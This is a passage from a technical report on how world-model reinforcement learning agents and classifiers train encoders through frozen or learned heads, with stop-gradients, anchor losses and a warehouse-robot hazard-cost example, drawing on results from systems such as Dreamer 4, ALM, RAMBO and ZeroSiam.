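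TD-MPC2 also limits how large features can grow by dividing them into groups and normalizing each group so that its values are positive and sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues call this essential for stable training. With one set of hyperparameters, TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks.

| Design | What trains the encoder | What the reward head learns from | Where the policy's gradient stops |
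|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Reconstruction, agreement with predicted features, and prediction of reward and episode end | Recorded rewards | At the actor |
| MuZero | Prediction of reward, value and the search's moves | Recorded rewards | It reaches the encoder, as a labelled loss |
| TD-MPC2 | Prediction of the next features, reward and value | Recorded rewards | At the policy network |
| Dreamer 4 | Reconstruction of partly hidden video frames | Recorded rewards, until the head is frozen | At the policy head |

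The policy can still influence the encoder after its gradient is stopped. TD-MPC2's value label is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the action that the policy would take next. If the policy finds an action whose value is overestimated, the label rises and the encoder trains to fit it. To limit this, Hansen and colleagues train five value heads, pick two at random and use the lower estimate.

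### Dreamer 4 in three phases

Dreamer 4 separates the two kinds of training more strictly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game.

In the first phase, a network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames into features. Training hides up to 90% of the patches in a frame, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct the whole frame. Hafner and colleagues then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer to predict its features from earlier features and the player's actions. The tokenizer is what this report calls the encoder, and it never receives a gradient from reward. But the later heads read the transformer's output, so changes in the transformer also matter.

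The second phase adds a policy head and a reward head. Both receive the current task, such as mining a diamond, and learn from the recordings to predict the player's actions and rewards over the next several steps. These labelled losses also update the transformer, which keeps training on video prediction to preserve that ability. The part of the transformer that handles the task can use the video features, but information can't flow the other way. Otherwise the model might learn from successful recordings that being assigned a task makes the desired object appear.

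Reinforcement learning begins in the third phase. The transformer generates imagined play, starting from recorded situations. The reward head scores the play, and a new value head learns to predict the total reward. The policy head then makes an action more likely if the imagined total reward was at least as high as the value head's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. A penalty keeps the policy near a frozen copy of the policy learned from human players. Only the policy and value heads change, while the reward head and the features it reads stay frozen.

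Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer in this phase gives small additional benefits but takes more computation. They say a developer who did this would have to keep applying the video-prediction, policy-imitation and reward losses "to preserve their functions". Their policy loss uses only the sign of the difference between return and estimate, so it doesn't directly push features towards higher predicted reward. Updating the transformer to improve the policy would still change the features that the reward head takes as input, but the labelled reward loss would keep the head's predictions tied to recorded rewards.

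Reward can also bias a world model through the choice of training data. Half of the sequences used in the later phases show the player completing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues leave these out of the video-prediction loss "to avoid optimistic generations". A robot's world model trained mostly on trips that ended safely would similarly learn that trips are safer than they are, even without any gradient from a cost head.

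Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. The best comparison agent, built on a pretrained vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11% and never found a diamond. Reinforcement learning in the third phase raised success rates over imitation alone, especially for the hardest items, so the policy could improve substantially while the features stayed fixed.

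### Is the separation still standard?

Systems published in 2026 mostly separate world-model learning from policy learning. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) names DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 as recent state-of-the-art examples of the approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

*Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redesigns how DreamerV3 predicts future features so that errors grow less over long rollouts. It keeps DreamerV3's reward head and actor-critic method, and still trains the world model on observed sequences and the actor and critic on imagined ones. It beat DreamerV3 on eight of nine simulated control tasks.

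*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, May 2026) adds noise to the features of the next observation and learns to remove it. The gradient from this denoising task trains the encoder, along with supervised losses for reward and episode end. Blocking the denoising gradient hurt performance on five Atari games, and adding a reconstruction gradient hurt it slightly. Prediction can therefore replace reconstruction as the encoder's main training signal.

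JEDI's actor learns by REINFORCE, which avoids sending a gradient through the many noise-removal steps, so no gradient from the predicted reward reaches the features. But the gradient of the action's probability can still pass through the actor into the features, so a developer who wants the encoder unaffected has to block that route as well.

Timor and colleagues also bounded how much errors in the reward head and in the predicted dynamics can change a policy's estimated total reward. A reward head that is wrong by at most ε at each step can change this estimate by up to ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step could therefore change the total by as much as 10. This is a worst case, and in 525 numerical tests the full bound was typically about 65 times larger than the actual error.

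Timor and colleagues prove that random reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average, but averaging over more rollouts can't remove the effect of a systematic bias. An encoder trained to raise its own predicted reward would produce such a bias.

### An encoder trained to raise predicted reward

Aligned Latent Models (ALM) deliberately removes the usual separation. In *Simplifying Model-based RL*, Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) argue that separate objectives can conflict. An encoder trained to reconstruct images may keep details that the policy doesn't need, and a world model trained for average accuracy may be wrong in the situations the policy steers toward. ALM therefore trains the encoder, world model and policy on versions of one objective, obtaining high reward while keeping the predicted features consistent with real observations.

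For the encoder and world model, training maximises

Σ γⁱ [r(zᵢ, aᵢ) − KL(m(zᵢ₊₁ | zᵢ, aᵢ) ‖ ē(zᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ₊₁))] + γᴷ Q(z_K, π(z_K))

The sum runs over K steps, with K = 3 in the main version. The encoder turns the first observation into features z, and the world model m predicts the later features from recorded actions a. The heads r and Q estimate the reward and the future value, and π is the policy. The KL term acts as the anchor by penalising differences between the predicted features and those that ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, computes from the actual next observation s.

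Ghugare and colleagues derive this objective from a lower bound on the expected return, so raising the bound in training raises the guaranteed minimum for the reward the agent can expect to actually obtain. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover their practical version, which omits a logarithm from the reward and gives less weight to the consistency term in the policy's objective.

The theorem and the practical algorithm also use different rewards, and this difference matters more for the encoder. The theorem uses the true reward for the real state and action, which is fixed once the action is recorded and so would give the encoder no gradient. The practical algorithm uses a reward head that reads the features, which the encoder can change. The reward term is therefore a score loss, because its entire contribution to the encoder's gradient comes from raising the predicted reward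 for the same recorded action.

Unlike a permanently frozen head, ALM's reward and value heads keep training on real experience. This training uses labelled losses that update the heads but not the encoder. Suppose the warehouse robot's encoder halves its hazard feature and the world model halves its predictions to match. The consistency term need not rise, because the predictions still match the encoder's output. ALM's head would then learn to multiply the feature by six instead of three, restoring the reported cost, whereas a frozen head would keep multiplying by three and report half the original cost.

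In the experiments, removing the consistency term sharply reduced performance and led the encoder to give different states the same features. On a simulated running robot, the full model's predictions stayed close to the encoded features for about 20 steps, but without the term they diverged after two. Of all these world-model experiments, these results come closest to showing a score loss destroying an encoder's features. They don't prove that the reward term caused the damage, because removing the consistency term also removes most of what teaches the encoder and world model about the observations.

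Removing the value term from the encoder's objective made little difference. Ghugare and colleagues suspect that value heads that overestimate already encourage exploration, which was the term's expected benefit. They didn't test the encoder with only the reward term removed, so it isn't clear whether pushing the encoder towards higher predicted reward helped.

After 200,000 steps, the complete ALM method had the highest score on four of five simulated movement tasks, including 5,306 on a simplified humanoid, where the next best method reached 1,470. Its objective was a biased estimate of the real return, but this bias varied less between situations than that of REDQ, which uses the lowest estimate from a random subset of its value heads. A bias that is the same for every action doesn't change which action looks best, though it could still defeat an alarm with a fixed threshold. The tasks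 supplied positions and velocities directly, so they don't test whether ALM's representation would leave out a small object in an image.

### How optimistic does the model become?

In theory, ALM's world model is optimistic even after perfect training. Ghugare and colleagues show that the model that maximizes the bound multiplies each outcome's true probability by its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an aisle is equally likely to be clear, with a reward of 3, or to contain a heater, with a reward of 1. This model gives the clear aisle a probability of 75% and the heater 25%.

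This optimism has a limit, since an outcome that never happens keeps a probability of zero. It also doesn't depend on the units of reward, because doubling both rewards leaves the probabilities the same. The practical version drops the logarithm, which makes it depend on those units. It multiplies each probability by the exponential of the reward, which gives the clear aisle 88%, or 98% if the rewards double to 6 and 2. The scale of the reward therefore controls the strength of the bias, as λ does when a cost is added to an anchor loss.

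Optimism can be useful when an agent is free to explore. If a robot's model overrates an unfamiliar aisle, the robot goes there, and the data it collects correct the model. This correction requires a loss that compares the model's prediction with a label for what the robot found. If the cost head is frozen and the encoder is trained only to lower the head's output, the robot could drive up to the heater and learn nothing from the visit.

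Offline learning, in which an agent has only a fixed dataset, calls for the opposite bias. A policy trained inside a learned model tends to seek out places where the model is wrong in its favour, and no new data will correct the mistake. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, therefore train the model to make the policy's prospects look worse. The model minimises

λV − E[log T(s′, r | s, a)]

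where V is the policy's estimated value inside the model, T is the probability the model gives to the next state s′ and reward r, and E is the average over the recorded data. The second term rewards accurate predictions of what is in the dataset. Training alternates between improving the policy in the model and making the model slightly harsher on that policy.

The dataset limits the model's pessimism. With a small λ (0.0003 in most runs), the accuracy term dominates wherever there are recordings, and the model becomes pessimistic mainly where there are none. In the theory behind the method, the model must stay within a fixed distance of the best fit to the data. With high probability, the lowest value that any such model gives a policy is no higher than the policy's true value.

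RAMBO scored a total of 826 on 12 datasets of simulated robot movement with these pessimistic updates and 694 without them. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset after testing them in the real environment. When they chose the settings from training data alone, the total was still 786. On six maze tasks, however, RAMBO scored only 67, while the best method without a world model scored 378. Rigter and colleagues also mention an earlier method that learns both an optimistic and a pessimistic model to guide exploration. Unlike RAMBO, it needs estimates of the model's uncertainty.

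RAMBO's loss has the same form as an anchor loss plus a weighted score, and its bias also grows where the anchor is weak. The bias is safer because its sign makes the model pessimistic. In an unmapped aisle, a pessimistic model might predict a heater that isn't there, and the robot would take a longer route, whereas an encoder trained to lower its hazard cost would tend to miss a heater that is there. However, RAMBO changes only the predicted future and works directly on measured states, with no learned encoder, so it doesn't provide evidence of what a score loss does to features.

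### The missing experiment

None of these systems trains an encoder to raise the score of a permanently frozen reward head. Dreamer 4 freezes the reward head during reinforcement learning, but it also freezes the features. ALM trains its features to raise the score, but it keeps correcting the head. The relevant case for a hard-wired cost would combine a frozen head, as in Dreamer 4, with an encoder that keeps changing, as in ALM.

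Researchers could test this with existing tools. They could take a trained agent such as TD-MPC2, for which Hansen and colleagues have released more than 300 checkpoints, freeze its reward head, and continue training copies of the encoder on the same recordings. One copy would train only to predict future features. Others would also train to raise the frozen head's output, each with a different weight on that term. Another would train through the frozen head on recorded rewards, to check whether labels prevent the problem. A final copy would train to raise its head's output while the head kept learning, as in ALM.

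The most informative control would train a second copy of the encoder to lower the predicted reward instead of raising it. If the head's gradient directs the drift, predictions on a fixed set of held-out observations should become too high for the copy trained to raise reward and too low for the copy trained to lower it. If the extra loss only interferes with learning, both copies should get worse, but their errors should not consistently have opposite signs.

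The researchers would also need to check whether the features had lost information. A simulator records the true position of every object, so they could train a new decoder to recover those positions from each encoder's features. Recalibrating the frozen head would help only if the decoder succeeded. Repeating the test with smaller objects, such as those in the tasks Morihira and colleagues built, would show whether weakly anchored features are lost first.

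All of this can run on fixed recordings, so that the agent's behaviour doesn't complicate the result. A second stage would let each agent act on its altered features and collect new data, to test whether its choices speed up the drift or expose it.

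## When is it safe or useful to train through a fixed head?

Training an encoder through a fixed head works well when the loss compares the head's output with a trustworthy label. The head gives the encoder a stable target, and constant features can't fit the labels. But labels constrain only the observations and features they cover. If they cover only heaters, the encoder can represent heaters accurately and still be wrong about steam pipes.

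### Classifiers whose last layer never learns

An image classifier's last layer normally learns along with the layers below it. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, replaced it with a random matrix that training never updated. The matrix assigns each class a direction in feature space, at right angles to all the others. The score for class i is

α qᵢ · h + bᵢ

where qᵢ is the fixed direction for that class and h is the feature vector, rescaled to length 1. Only the overall scale α and the offsets bᵢ still learn. The encoder has to move each image's features towards the direction already assigned to its class.

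| Network | Images | Accuracy with a trained last layer (%) | Accuracy with a fixed last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03 | 93.14 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73 | 77.67 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9 | 65.4 |

Fixing the layer lowered accuracy by at most half a point, even in ShuffleNet, where that layer holds more than half the weights. On CIFAR-10, the fixed version had a higher error on its training images but was just as accurate on new ones.

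Labels prevent collapse here because no single feature vector suits every class. With ten equally common classes, if the encoder gives every image the same features, the head gives every image the same probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its average can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.30. If each image's features point along its own class's direction instead, and α is 10, the correct class gets a probability of 99.96% and the loss is about 0.0004. An entropy loss would also be close to zero in this case, but it would be just as low if every image's features pointed along the direction for "pallet".

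The fixed directions also have to suit the task. When Hoffer and colleagues fixed the word vectors and output layer of a language model, random directions gave poor results. Directions from word2vec, which places related words near each other, worked better, but the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was still 81.2, compared with 74.1 when everything was trained. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that directions at right angles suit words badly because many words are related.

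Later designs often use a simplex, in which all class directions are equally far apart. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) describes several such designs, including one that trains the classifier towards the nearest simplex, instead of fixing it there, to improve stability. *BEP* (2025), a method for training networks with binary weights, performs best with a fixed output layer whose class vectors are well separated.

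A fixed head can also keep new features compatible with old ones when developers replace an encoder. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) trains the new encoder on two classification losses, one through its own classifier and one through the old, frozen classifier. *CoReS* (2021) uses a fixed simplex classifier to keep the features in the same place across updates.

The closest example to the warehouse robot has a frozen reward head. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, first trained an agent on one kind of observation, such as coordinates in a maze. They then switched to another, such as an overhead image of the maze, and trained a new encoder on

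L_base + λ (L_P + L_R)

L_base is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. L_P is the error in predicting the next features, and L_R is the error in predicting the reward the agent actually received. The gradients of L_P and L_R pass through a frozen dynamics model and a frozen reward head, both from the first task. Across seven environments, this made learning in the new task faster and more stable.

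The method assumes that every new observation corresponds to an old one with the same rewards and dynamics. This would be true for a robot given a better thermal camera, but not for one that encounters a kind of hazard its old reward head never covered.

### New features for an old language model

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* trained its vision encoder only on image captions, about three million in total, but the system could then answer questions about images. On a standard test, it got 29.5% right with no examples in the prompt and 38.2% with four. When training also updated the language model, the scores were 24.0% and 29.2%.

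Much of this performance came from the language model's guesses. A version trained with blacked-out images still scored 26.2% with no examples, so the images added only 3.3 points.

In *Penguin-VL*, Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2026) first trained vision encoders through a frozen language model on up to 240 million samples, then trained all the weights together. In one test with SigLIP2, an existing image encoder, the average score on five benchmarks was 32.4 without the frozen stage, 36.7 with 24 million samples and 39.2 with 240 million. The gain may come partly from the extra data, since no run used the same samples with an unfrozen language model.

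Zhang and colleagues also started an encoder from the weights of a text-only language model. It scored 49.3, compared with 45.9 for the best SigLIP2 version. Both had trained through the frozen model, so this difference reflects the encoder's design and starting point.

An encoder can be trained with gradients from one language model and then used with another. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) trains a vision encoder with a small model built from the first layers of a large one. The large model can then use the encoder without further training.

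However, a frozen head may limit what the system can learn. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that freezing a text-only model seems to restrict its understanding of non-text inputs, and that many of the strongest models of this kind train the text model alongside the encoders.

### When the head fits badly

A labelled loss can damage good features if the head is wrong, because training may change the encoder to make up for the head's error. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this for linear encoders and heads. For an observation x with recorded answer y, the encoder's weights B change in proportion to

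(y − v · Bx) v xᵀ

where v is the head. If an input is always zero in the training data, the encoder's weights for that input never change.

Suppose the robot's camera measures heat from electric heaters, x₁, and steam pipes, x₂, separately. The encoder computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 1, and the head multiplies h by 3. The true cost is 6 per unit of heat from either source, so the features are fine but the head's multiplier is too small. The recordings show heaters but no pipes.

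| What learns from the heater recordings | Final multiplier | Reported cost of one unit of heater heat | Reported cost of one unit of pipe heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Encoder and head together | 3.35 | 6 | 3.35 |
| Head first, then both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three versions fit the recordings perfectly. When only the encoder learns, w₁ doubles and w₂ stays at 1, so the robot reports half the true cost of a pipe. Training both at once barely helps, because w₁ rises to 1.79 before the multiplier has risen far. When the head learns first, it removes the error, so the encoder then stays the same.

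Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that started with pretrained encoders and new heads. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others with different kinds of images, such as photographs when the training set contained sketches.

| Training | Average accuracy on familiar data (%) | Average accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and random head together | 85.1 | 59.3 |
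| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then both | 85.7 | 68.9 |

On one animal dataset, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts this difference, but it is small. Fitting the head first had a much larger effect, cutting the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

The method depends on good pretrained features, and the proof that it avoids distortion assumes perfect ones. Later results are mixed. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), where many users adapt a shared model to their own data, fitting the head first consistently beat the other methods and reduced feature distortion. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that when data are scarce, training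 the whole model often makes it notably worse, even after fitting the head first.

### Head-first training in robots

When robot developers attach a new action head to a pretrained vision-language model, they now have to decide whether to train the model through that head. The head turns the model's features into movements, and recorded movements serve as labels. Both parts usually learn, so experiments on these systems mainly test whether the head's gradient should reach the features.

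Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that gradients from a randomly initialised action head made robots worse at following instructions. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of trash instead. But the robots failed when the vision-language model was frozen, because its original features were inadequate for control. The model had to learn about movement from some labelled signal.

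*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first trained the action head on images without instructions, then trained the whole system. In a simulated pick-and-place test, this raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unseen objects, and from 34% to 58% when the surroundings were also new. Blocking the head's gradient after the first stage gave 74% and 62%. With a pretrained head, letting the gradient through therefore helped when only the objects were new, but slightly hurt when the surroundings were new too.

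The first stage can also introduce bias. *SCAP* (2026) found that training the head on only one kind of input can weaken its later use of images and text together. *SCAP* instead randomly hides parts of both during the first stage.

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, trained driving models with and without letting the action head's gradient reach the vision-language model. In some of the models, the vision-language model also learned to predict the recorded movements as text-like tokens. Without token prediction, letting the gradient through reduced the error in predicted paths by about 25% and raised average progress along the route in a driving simulator from 42.5% to 60.1%. With token prediction, it raised progress from 60.0% to 70.3% but hardly changed the error in predicted paths.

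Head-first training was less useful here, reaching 62.5% with both the gradient and the tokens, below the 70.3% from training everything together. All runs had the same total steps, so the head-first model had fewer steps of joint training. Every model also kept training on general vision-language tasks, which may have protected its features from the random head. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

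With the tokens and staged training, models that received the gradient drove as far or farther but caused more collisions, a safety problem that was not visible in route progress.

### What the labels leave free

In the steam-pipe example, missing labels leave an existing error in place, and adding a score loss can make it grow. Suppose every labelled recording shows a heater with a cost of 6, and the loss is (C − 6)² + C. The reported cost for heaters settles at 5.5, because the label keeps it from drifting further. Pipes have no recorded costs, so only the score loss applies to them. As in the earlier example without an anchor, w₂ keeps falling until hotter pipes look safer, while a test on heaters still shows an error of only 0.5.

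Labels also may not fully determine the features, even on the observations they cover. With a linear head that has 100 input features and 10 outputs, the features can change in at least 90 independent directions without changing the outputs. *Task Adaptation Through Guidance in Frozen Feature Upsampling* (2026) uses this to change an image model's features without altering a frozen head's outputs. The changed features can still affect the final result by changing how another module combines parts of the image. Similarly, labels for the robot's hazard cost wouldn't prevent training from changing features that only its navigation system uses.

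An encoder may also fit the labels by using the wrong information. Robot recordings often pair many images with a single instruction, so the scene alone can be enough to predict the movement. Xu and colleagues tested two robot models, OpenVLA and π₀, after moving the objects or naming a different object in the instruction. Both models failed every time. The labels they were trained on were correct, but the models could fit them without using the instruction.

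An anchor loss can help where labels are scarce. Captions describe charts poorly, so Zhang and colleagues also trained their encoder to match the features of an existing image encoder, which let them use charts without captions. In a smaller experiment, this raised the score on a chart benchmark from 11.6 to 17.4.

### Refitting the head to follow the encoder

As with ALM, refitting the head can restore the correct reading if the encoder has kept the relevant information. For example, if the encoder halves a hazard feature, raising the head's multiplier from 3 to 6 corrects for it. Sun and colleagues refit their heads continuously during the first task. Because the encoder changes at every step, the heads learn from a copy of it that is updated only occasionally.

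However, once the designers allow refitting, the penalty for heat depends on whoever supplies the labels. If an operator who wants faster deliveries records only half the true cost, the refitted multiplier stays at 3, so the head looks unchanged even though the robot now reports half the hazard.

The labels must also be independent of the altered encoder. The designers could save the original encoder and use its outputs, provided it was accurate and the camera hasn't changed. Or they could leave the cost formula alone and fit a translation from the new features to thermometer readings. The labels would then record how hot something is, and the original formula would still determine how much that matters. Someone would still have to protect the translation from tampering, because doubling or halving its output has the same effect as changing the cost head.

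### What a practitioner can check

The source of the labels matters first, because a thermometer reading or an inspector's judgment can show that the cost head is wrong, while labels made from the head's own recent outputs can't. Another test, based on the blacked-out images in the frozen language model experiment, is to compare the robot's cost predictions with and without its camera. If it predicts costs almost as well without the camera, the labels are teaching the encoder very little about what the camera sees.

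Coverage tests should hold back whole categories, such as all steam pipes, instead of a random sample of recordings. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data poorly. Tests should also break likely shortcuts, for example by placing a heater in an aisle that has always been cool.

If the loss includes the cost, the anchor has to be strong enough wherever labels are missing. Because the shift in the features grows with the weight on the cost, an engineer can train a second encoder with half that weight and compare the two on the same held-out hazards. If their readings differ consistently, the cost term is probably moving the features. Developers can also limit changes to the encoder directly. For example, WiSE-FT, a method compared in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), averages the fine-tuned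 weights with the original ones.

Training length matters most when a score loss is present, because that loss can keep changing the encoder after it has fitted the labels. Tracking the features of a fixed set of observations during training helps detect this. If they keep moving in one direction after the labelled error has levelled off, something other than the labels is probably driving them. Stopping early won't make up for a poor head or missing data. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

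## What does a stop-gradient block, and what does it leave open?

A stop-gradient blocks one path from a loss to an encoder. Gradients from the same loss can still reach the encoder through other paths, and people or algorithms can still select encoders that happen to yield low costs. Developers also use stop-gradients for an unrelated purpose, to keep an encoder from collapsing when it learns to predict its own features, and an agent can have either safeguard without the other.

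### Shielding the encoder from a cost

For a robot that plans with a world model, the computation takes three lines:

h = f(x)

s = stop(h)

C = 3 × m(s, π(s))

The encoder f turns the observation x into a hazard feature h, and s is a stop-gradient copy of h with the same value. The actor π chooses an action from s, the world model m predicts the next hazard feature, and the frozen head multiplies that prediction by three to give the cost. The cost's gradient flows back through the head and the world model to the actor and stops at s, so it doesn't train the encoder. Labelled losses and anchor losses use h itself, so they still do.

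Suppose the hazard is h = w × x, with w = 1 and x = 2. The actor moves the robot back by a distance of v × s, with v = 0.5 and s = 2, and the world model subtracts that distance from h. The predicted cost is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. Its slope with respect to v is −6, so training makes the robot back away farther. Moving the stop-gradient doesn't change that slope, but it does change the slope with respect to the encoder's weight w.

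| Inputs with a stop-gradient | Slope of the cost for w | Effect of a training step on w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Lowers it |
| The actor's only | 6 | Lowers it twice as fast |
| The world model's only | −3 | Raises it |
| Both | 0 | None |

Blocking the gradient only at the actor's input makes the problem worse, because the action path was partly offsetting the direct path. Blocking it only at the world model's input leaves the action path open, and training then makes the encoder exaggerate the heat so that the robot retreats farther. The stop-gradient has to come before the features split between the actor and the world model if the actor is to be trained without changing the encoder.

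A stop-gradient blocks the cost's gradient only from what comes before it. The world model comes after it, so the cost can still train the model to predict less hazard. If the model multiplied its prediction by a trainable weight k, starting at 1, the gradient of the cost with respect to k would be 3, and each training step would lower k. DreamerV2 avoids this by keeping the world model fixed while the actor learns.

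### Holding a prediction target still

Many encoders learn by predicting their own next features. With g as the predictor, a as the action and x′ as the next observation, the loss is

‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖²

An encoder that gives every observation the same features makes this loss zero. Without a stop-gradient on the target f(x′), each update moves the prediction and the target towards each other, whereas with one it moves only the prediction. The target usually comes from the encoder's current weights (a detached target) or from a slowly updated average of its past weights (a moving-average target).

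This stop-gradient blocks the prediction loss from reaching the encoder through the prediction target. A cost added to the same training can still reach the encoder through f(x). Blocking that cost takes a separate stop-gradient, and the two are easy to confuse because one algorithm often contains both. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, for example, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) block the gradient through the prediction target and also block the actor loss from reaching the encoder through the critic's input.

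They also prove that holding the target still prevents collapse in a simple case. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The encoder is linear, z = φᵀh, where h now stands for a fixed number of recent observations and actions.
- The predictor is linear too, and predicts θ_zᵀz + θ_aᵀa.
- The squared prediction error, with a stop-gradient on the target, is the only loss.
- The predictor is always at a stationary point for the current encoder, where its own gradient is zero.
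- Training moves in infinitely small steps.

Under these conditions, φᵀφ never changes. The encoder has one weight vector for each feature, and this matrix gives the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. If two vectors start perpendicular with length 1, they stay that way, so they can rotate but can't shrink to zero or merge.

Because the predictor is at a stationary point, its prediction error e is uncorrelated with the features z, so the average of z eᵀ is zero. The encoder's weights change in proportion to −(average of h eᵀ) θ_zᵀ. Multiplying this by φᵀ turns h into z and gives zero, so φᵀφ stays constant. A gradient through the target would add a term that does not cancel, and so in general would a cost term, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to training with a score loss.

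The condition also doesn't specify which information the encoder keeps. A random linear encoder with perpendicular weights meets it before any training, whether or not its features respond to heat.

The experiments partly extend the result to nonlinear encoders. On four simulated movement tasks, Ni and colleagues started encoders with 50 independent feature directions. Without a stop-gradient, the number fell sharply and the agents earned less reward. Fewer directions were lost with detached or moving-average targets. On 20 grid-world tasks, only the moving-average target preserved the number of directions. The detached target lost some, though fewer than training without a stop-gradient. Murphy (2025) describes convergence in the general nonlinear case as an open problem in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field.

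### ZeroSiam adds a second branch

ZeroSiam, the method that Chen and colleagues designed for test-time adaptation, applies the same idea to entropy. It passes an image's features to the classifier twice, once directly and once through a small linear predictor. If p is the prediction from the direct branch and q the prediction from the branch with the extra predictor, the loss is

H(q) + D(q, stop(p))

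H is entropy, and D is the KL divergence between the two predictions, summed over both directions. Training updates the predictor and the encoder's normalisation layers.

Suppose the direct branch gives "pallet" a probability p of 70%. If the other branch's probability q is also 70%, the disagreement D is zero and the loss is 0.61. Raising q to 80% lowers the loss to 0.55, but raising it to 99% increases the loss to 1.14, because the added disagreement outweighs the gain in certainty. The stop-gradient prevents an update from removing the disagreement by making p more certain too.

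The stop-gradient would do nothing without the predictor, because the two branches would be identical. D and its gradient would then be zero, and the method would reduce to Tent. With a vision transformer and images sorted by class, Tent's accuracy was 47.3%. A fixed predictor, made by adding small random weights to the identity, raised it to 60.7%, and a trained predictor raised it to 64.1%, so most of the gain comes from making the branches different.

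Averaged over five image models and four kinds of corruption, ZeroSiam did well in settings where Tent struggles:

| Test condition | No adaptation (%) | Tent (%) | Best other method (%) | ZeroSiam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by class | 29.0 | 30.9 | 43.1 | 52.9 |
| One image at a time | 29.0 | 33.2 | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| Adapting only on initially misclassified images | 29.0 | 21.7 | 33.8 | 52.0 |

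When 15 corruptions were mixed in one stream, ZeroSiam scored 44.2%, slightly ahead of EATA at 42.9%, and other methods did better on two of the five models. ZeroSiam took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images, the same as Tent.

If both branches gave every image the same class with certainty, H and D would both be zero, so a collapsed solution can still minimize the loss, although Chen and colleagues argue that the design rules this out. The protection against collapse must therefore come from the path that training takes. Their theorem that entropy settles above a positive level also concerns this path and depends on further assumptions.

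In ZeroSiam, the entropy gradient still reaches the encoder through the predictor, so the design restrains a score loss but does not block it. A similar design would give the warehouse robot limited protection because both branches use the same features. If the encoder halved its hazard feature, the direct branch's reading would also halve, and the disagreement between the branches would not necessarily grow.

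### Features that vary but carry no signal

*The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called signal collapse, in which an encoder avoids constant features but still fails to capture the information that matters.

One analysis covers a linear encoder that learns from T observations, each with d numbers and random noise of standard deviation σ. Noise at one moment is unrelated to noise at the next, but a finite recording contains accidental correlations of order σ²√(d/T). With the target held fixed, training favours the parts of the current features that predict it. If the accidental correlations are stronger than those of the real signal, the encoder can learn the noise.

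The usual checks won't reveal this. Ren and colleagues compare an encoder that captures the signal with one that captures only noise. The variances and correlations of their features differ only by an overall scale, which a term that controls variance can remove. With σ = 0.3, a linear probe recovers about 92% of the variance in the true state from the good encoder and none from the bad one. The probe must be tested on recordings the encoder hasn't seen, because the accidental correlations look real in the training data.

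Ren and colleagues simulated a point moving around a circle and hid it in 32 noisy measurements. Encoders with a stop-gradient failed most often on short recordings, as the analysis predicts, and on fast motion, which it doesn't explain. A method that used no stop-gradient and kept the features spread out along random directions recovered the circle much more reliably.

Removing the stop-gradient creates a different risk, because training can then lower the loss by discarding information that is hard to predict. On a block-pushing task, three methods without a stop-gradient lost the block's position. Stop-gradient methods tended to keep information about such objects, although this depended on the predictor. On a cube-moving task, switching to a predictor that copies the current features by default cut the stop-gradient method's success rate from 80.4% to 51.4%, and the features no longer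 encoded the cube.

For the warehouse robot, a heater that switches on without warning is the kind of object that a method without a stop-gradient might drop.

### What cutting the gradient can cost

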